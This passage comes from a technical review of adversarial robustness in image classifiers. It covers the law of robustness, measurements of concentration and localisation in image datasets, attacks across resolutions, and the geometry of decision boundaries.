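A large Lipschitz constant does not necessarily make typical inputs vulnerable, either. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Such a function may be steep only near the training examples, where new inputs almost never fall. The theorems on random networks are stronger in this respect, because they show that a boundary lies near almost any given input.

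Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In published experiments on MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, assuming an effective dimension in the thousands, they suggest 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. They also cite work that puts this dimension at about 40, which would lower the estimate to 560 million, within the range of those networks. They prefer a higher value because data confined to a small region concentrate as if they had more dimensions.

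### Later versions of the law

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the concentration assumption. For arbitrary data in a bounded region, the bound falls to order √(n/p), without the factor √d. A second bound, of order n^(1/d), does not depend on p, but n^(1/d) is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10. The large number of parameters required for smoothness thus comes from the concentration of the data, and it is uncertain how much of this requirement applies to photographs.

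Peter studies an intermediate case, distributions with exponential tails, such as independent Laplace variables. The original bound still holds if p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n, which is about 3 million for CIFAR-10. Above that, the bound weakens. If we leave out the same constant as before, the law rules out an L of 1 only below about 22 million parameters (including the logarithmic factor) instead of 154 million. Peter also constructs distributions for which this kind of weakening is unavoidable, though only in vastly larger networks.

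For two-layer networks, the limit on parameter size is unnecessary when the activation function is continuous and piecewise linear, as ReLU is. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L of order √(n/m) for m hidden units, up to a logarithm. Each unit creates a kink along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel everywhere. No kink can change the function's slope by more than 2L, so huge weights on different surfaces cannot cancel to produce a smooth function. For CIFAR-10, an L of order 1 requires around 50,000 hidden units, again about 154 million parameters. Whether the limit is needed for other activation functions is still open at most widths.

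*The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version of the law of robustness for classifiers. A classifier that fits its training labels with far fewer than nd parameters must have either a large Lipschitz constant or little confidence in its predictions. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to common classification losses. The law still applies when a large network is compressed into a small one. Bubeck and Sellke show that choosing which s of p parameters to keep improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor over having s parameters from the start.

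Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a network is smooth, however. Peter describes results by Bombari and colleagues (2023) for two simplified models of wide networks. In the random-features model, which trains only the output layer, the network stays sensitive to small perturbations however many parameters it has. In the neural tangent kernel model, which describes lazy training, a network with an even activation function, ψ(−t) = ψ(t), becomes about as smooth as the law allows once p reaches order nd. Even functions have no linear part, so they remove the fixed direction that fools random ReLU networks on almost every input.

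## Tests on real images and trained networks

The theorems proving that adversarial examples are unavoidable assume that inputs are Gaussian, uniform or similarly spread out. Photographs are not, so researchers have had to measure whether a small set of errors must lie close to most images in standard collections. In 2026 they also studied how attacks change with the number of pixels and what a trained network's decision regions look like.

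### Concentration in image collections

Among classifiers that misclassify a share α of inputs, the least vulnerable is the one whose error set grows least when we add all points within distance ε. For standard Gaussian inputs and l2 distance, that set is a half-space. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, but researchers can use sample images to search for sets that grow little.

Saeed Mahloujifar, Xiao Zhang and colleagues proposed a general method for measuring concentration in image datasets in 2019. For l∞ budgets, they searched among sets made up of everything outside a collection of boxes. They chose the set using one part of the images and measured its growth on the rest. Under a budget of 8/255 per colour value, their best set for CIFAR-10 grew from 5.9% to 18.1% of the test images. A classifier that was wrong exactly on this set would resist all perturbations within the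 budget on about 82% of images.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found sets that grow much more slowly. They search only among half-spaces, the sets of points x with w·x + b ≤ 0. The lp distance from any other point to the half-space is

(w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

so they can count the images within ε exactly. A good direction w has a small q-norm and a wide spread of images along it. To find one, the algorithm computes the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which the images vary most. It raises their coordinates to various powers, sets b so that the half-space contains a share α of the images, and keeps the half-space that grows least.

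The first test of the half-space method used Gaussian vectors with d = 784, for which theory gives the right answer. With α = 5% and an l∞ budget of 1, the slowest-growing set reaches 25.95%. The half-space method found a set that reaches 26.4%, while the best set from the 2019 method reaches 89.8%. The table gives results for image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| Images | Budget per colour value | Growth, 2019 method | Growth, half-spaces |
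|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% to 7.2% | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.1% to 17.5% | 5.2% to 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.8% to 10.2% | 5.2% to 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% to 18.1% | 5.2% to 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% to 28.8% | 5.2% to 7.3% |

One slow-growing set is enough to answer the question, because the true minimum growth cannot be higher. The 6.3% was measured on 30,000 test images, so its sampling error is only about 0.14 percentage points. Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier with a 5% error rate that withstands changes of 8/255 on 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on these datasets.

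The result does not provide a robust classifier. Building one from the half-space would require knowing the true class of every possible image, and the paper notes that such a classifier may not be learnable. The calculation also counts only misclassified points, so it does not show whether images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be robust. But the result does refute the argument that a 5% error rate alone makes most photographs vulnerable.

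### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approach the question from the other side and ask what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. They scale the inputs so that they lie in a ball of radius 1, at least ε from its surface. Suppose a classifier withstands all perturbations of length up to ε on all but a share δ of the inputs. Then at least one class has all but a share δ of its probability in a region of volume at most

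C exp(−dε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. In other words, the class is localised.

For the proof, let A be the classifier's region for the class. The safe inputs lie in the core of A, the set of points whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely inside A. The union of these balls also lies inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the d-th root of the union's volume is at least the sum of the d-th roots of the volumes of the core and one ball. The core therefore has at most (1 − ε)^d times the volume of A. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

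However, localisation in this sense is a weak condition. Inputs are already assumed to stay at least ε from the surface, which confines them to a ball of radius 1 − ε with only (1 − ε)^d of the original volume. The existence of a robust classifier only makes the bound relative to the region of one class instead of the whole ball.

Localisation is also not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. Suppose each class has a set containing at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier that fails on at most a fraction δ + γ of inputs under perturbations of length ε. To construct it, we expand each set by ε, remove any part that overlaps with another class's expanded set, and assign what remains to the class.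 This argument uses only the gap between the classes, not their volumes.

An example on the unit sphere shows how such data can fall outside the inevitability theorems. The distance of class 1 from a fixed point P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is unbounded near P, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. A hyperplane separates the classes perfectly. In high dimensions, a perturbation of size 0.01 can change the class of 10% of class 1 inputs and almost no class 2 inputs.

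The paper constructs a robust classifier for data near a few low-dimensional linear subspaces, though its theorem gives no general method for finding one. This classifier approximates each input by a combination of a few training examples and predicts from their labels. The prediction provably stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, and this polyhedron can extend much further in some directions than in others. On MNIST images scaled to length 1, attacks of length 0.4 inside these polyhedra reduced the accuracy of a classifier based on randomised smoothing to less than 10%. The comparison favours the new classifier because its predictions cannot change inside its own polyhedra, whereas smoothing can certify perturbations outside them.

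### Localisation at different resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised image classes are and how this changes with resolution. They used the three datasets from their study of targeted attacks: seeds (VegSeed), food (Food-30) and AI-generated pictures sorted by generator (ResynthDB). For each class, they aligned a box with the principal components, made it just large enough to contain all the images, and calculated

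λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

The cube of pixel values has volume 1, so λ = 0 would mean that the class has the same volume as the cube. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ).

| Dataset | λ of a class, 32 × 32 pixels | λ of a class, 96 × 96 pixels | λ of the whole dataset, 96 × 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

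For VegSeed, the average side fell from 0.45 to 0.054. At 96 × 96 pixels, where d = 27,648, the box has a volume of about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. But the box for the whole dataset has an average side of only 0.10. Most of the localisation is therefore common to all classes, and is little evidence of whether a classifier can tell them apart robustly.

Part of the increase comes from using barely more images than dimensions, which makes the data look flatter in some directions than they are. A box with nonzero volume in 27,648 dimensions requires more than 27,648 images, and VegSeed has only 300 per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. For independent Gaussian samples, the apparent flattening would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 × 96 pixels but only 0.03 at 32 × 32. Altered copies of the same photographs are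 not independent, so the true effect may be larger, but it would have to be much larger to account for the whole increase of 2.1.

No plausible correction would make the inevitability theorem for the cube useful here. A class confined to a box of volume exp(−λd) has a maximum density of at least exp(λd), so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the mean squared change per colour value exceeds about λ/π. For λ = 2.91 this threshold is 0.93, nearly a change from black to white everywhere. Successful attacks typically make mean squared changes of up to 10⁻⁴, and the theorem would cover a change of that size only if λ were around 0.0003 or less.

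### Attacks at different resolutions

Trained networks nevertheless became easier to attack as the resolution increased, at least by one measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues combined four network designs with four kinds of training or defence. They trained each combination on each dataset at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, making 192 networks. They attacked every network with PGD and recorded the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

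For the most robust network at each resolution, this number fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and 23-fold on ResynthDB. But the number of colour values per image rose 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, so an attack of fixed l2 length would have a mean squared change 39 times smaller at the highest resolution even if the networks were no easier to fool. The table converts the results to l2 lengths.

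| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

For uniform images, the theorem for the cube suggests a constant perturbation length of at most about 1 at any resolution. The ResynthDB lengths are nearly constant and close to 1, but on Food-30 the length grew by a factor of 2.6 and ended far above 1. Unless PGD overestimated the necessary length about fivefold, the Food-30 network is more robust than any classifier could be on uniform images.

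The length of an attack alone can also be misleading, because distances between images grow with resolution. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies these distances by about 6.25. Relative to them, the Food-30 attacks shrank by a factor of 2.4, so by this measure networks become more vulnerable at higher resolution.

Geometry does not force networks for larger images to be more fragile relative to image size. A network for 400 × 400 images could first shrink each image to 64 × 64 by averaging neighbouring pixels and then apply the smaller network. An attacker would need the same mean squared change as before, which means a perturbation 6.25 times as long. The trained networks lost this robustness, presumably because they learned to use fine details that a small perturbation can alter. The especially large drop on ResynthDB fits this explanation, since the traces of an image generator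 may be faint. An ordinary ResNet-50 became more fragile there even in absolute terms, with the attack length falling from 0.29 to 0.16.

The networks based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so their input always has 150,528 dimensions. On Food-30, the mean squared change for the ordinary CLIP network still fell 6.5-fold between the lowest and highest resolutions. The network's input dimension cannot explain this drop. But the attacker of a 64 × 64 image controls only 12,288 numbers, and so is a low-dimensional adversary in the network's input space. Images at that resolution also contain less detail.

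The comparison is weaker because the most robust network is not always of the same type. On Food-30 it was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every resolution, while on ResynthDB three different designs ranked first. The last of these used JPEG compression, which can obstruct gradient attacks, so the length of 1.2 may be too high.

### The images a network assigns to a class

A classifier assigns a class to every possible image, including those that look like noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the region of images to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% probability. To sample this region, they started from uniform random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it exceeded 90%, clipping pixel values to the allowed range.

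They measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where the λ_i are now the variances along the principal components. The ratio is 1 if all variation is along one line and d if it is equal in all directions. For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy and no robustness to attack, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For photographs of a single class it was about 10, and an estimate based on distances between neighbouring images gave about 20. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave over 130,000 out of 150,528, again compared with about 20 for photographs. With CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same value as "a photo of a bedroom".

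The low ratio for photographs helps explain why Prescott and colleagues found so little concentration. If the participation ratio is 10, at least a tenth of the total variance lies along one direction. In noise with the same total variance, each direction has only 1/3,072 of it. The standard deviation of photographs along their leading direction is therefore at least 17 times that of noise. A half-space that cuts across this direction can grow very slowly under an l2 budget.

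Salvatore and colleagues argue that the high dimension of the network's regions explains adversarial examples, because a region that extends in almost every direction comes close to every image. Their model treats the region as a solid ellipsoid of dimension m, centred at a random point of the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point is about

(d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)²,

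where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Two independent uniform points differ by a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. The d − m dimensions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute the first term. In the remaining m dimensions, the points are about √(m/6) apart, and only the part of this distance beyond R counts.

With half-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500 for d = 3,072, almost as much as the 512 between two random points. For an ellipsoid of full dimension, the formula gives 11, which is too low because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere and so leaves out the effect of its short axes. A direct calculation gives 52, close to the paper's figure of about 50.

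### Whether the starting noise inflates the dimension

The samples for ordinary networks have almost exactly the same participation ratio as the noise they started from. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, but in a finite sample some directions look more variable than others, so a million noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet. A small change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinary network confident in any class, so the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise.

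Samples generated by the same procedure from photographs would probably keep the much lower dimension of photographs. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure from photographs, but they compared only the distances travelled, which were slightly shorter than from noise. Their comparison of 3,060 with 20 therefore partly reflects the difference between noise and photographs.

The measurements establish that almost any noise image has a confident example of every class nearby. But a high participation ratio does not mean that a class's region fills most of the space. No image can have two classes with a probability above 90%, so the regions for the ten classes cannot overlap and cannot each fill most of the cube. Even a linear classifier would give a ratio close to 3,072, because following its gradients changes the noise in only a few directions.

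The paper tests two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. More robust networks should have regions of lower dimension, and these regions should be further from random images. Both correlations were clear and also appeared on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio fell to about 250 and the squared distance reached about 600. Some samples from these networks were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, but only for classes with a low participation ratio.

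The starting noise matters less for these robust networks. A squared distance of 600 is larger than that between two random images, so the samples have probably lost most of their resemblance to the noise. Different starting points lead to similar pictures, which is a real property of the network.

But the two tests are not independent evidence that dimension causes vulnerability, because both numbers come from the same gradient runs, and a short run automatically preserves the noise's high dimension. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. When they classify a CIFAR-10 test image correctly, they typically give the correct class only 60% to 70% probability, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. Part of the extra distance may therefore come from requiring unusually high confidence. A more direct test would be to train a network specifically to reduce the dimension,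 which was not done for any of these networks.

Even a network with recognisable samples is still far from the limit set by concentration of measure. It withstands changes of 8/255 on 71% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the half-space found by Prescott and colleagues allows 93.7%.

### Fifty attack directions for each image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. For two ResNet-50 networks, the table gives the share of images for which a perturbation of a given length could change the class in the first and tenth directions.

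| Length | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

The distances grow slowly with the number of directions. The perturbations remain hard to see even in the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, but become noticeable at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated points, contrary to the early guess by Szegedy and colleagues.

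Flat boundaries could not produce this many directions. A CIFAR-10 image has nine other classes, and if the boundary with each were flat, the search would have at most nine gradients to follow and could find at most nine perpendicular directions. Any further perpendicular direction would be parallel to all the boundaries and never reach one. At least 41 of the 50 directions therefore exist only because the boundaries bend. The boundaries must also bend sharply. Suppose the shortest perturbation has length r, and a perturbation at right angles to it reaches the same boundary at length 2r. If the boundary is circular in the plane containing both, its radius is only 2.5r.

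Such sharp bends are compatible with the √(d/k) law for random subspaces, which requires the boundary to be nearly flat in most directions. Paiton and colleagues found much stronger curvature in the subspaces spanned by their attack directions than in random ones. The 50 directions make up less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions, so a random subspace overlaps little with them.

They also drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by an image's attack directions and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The boundary was usually only slightly further away than along the attack directions themselves, so an attacker who knows this 50-dimensional space could pick directions in it almost at random. However, the average distances leave out directions in which the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values. This excluded up to 60% of random directions for the ordinary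 network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one, so an attacker would fail more often than the distances suggest.

In the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, noise succeeded more often than flat boundaries allow. This could be because the boundaries curve towards the image or because the distance to them was overestimated. Paiton and colleagues found that, near adversarial examples, ordinary networks' boundaries tend to bend slightly away from the image on average over all directions, which favours the second explanation. This evidence is indirect, because the networks differ and the curvature at a single point may not describe the boundary over the much longer distances that noise covers.

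Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and more distant, and results for a larger network were similar. On MNIST, by contrast, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, partly because most pixels are already fully black or white and can change in only one direction.
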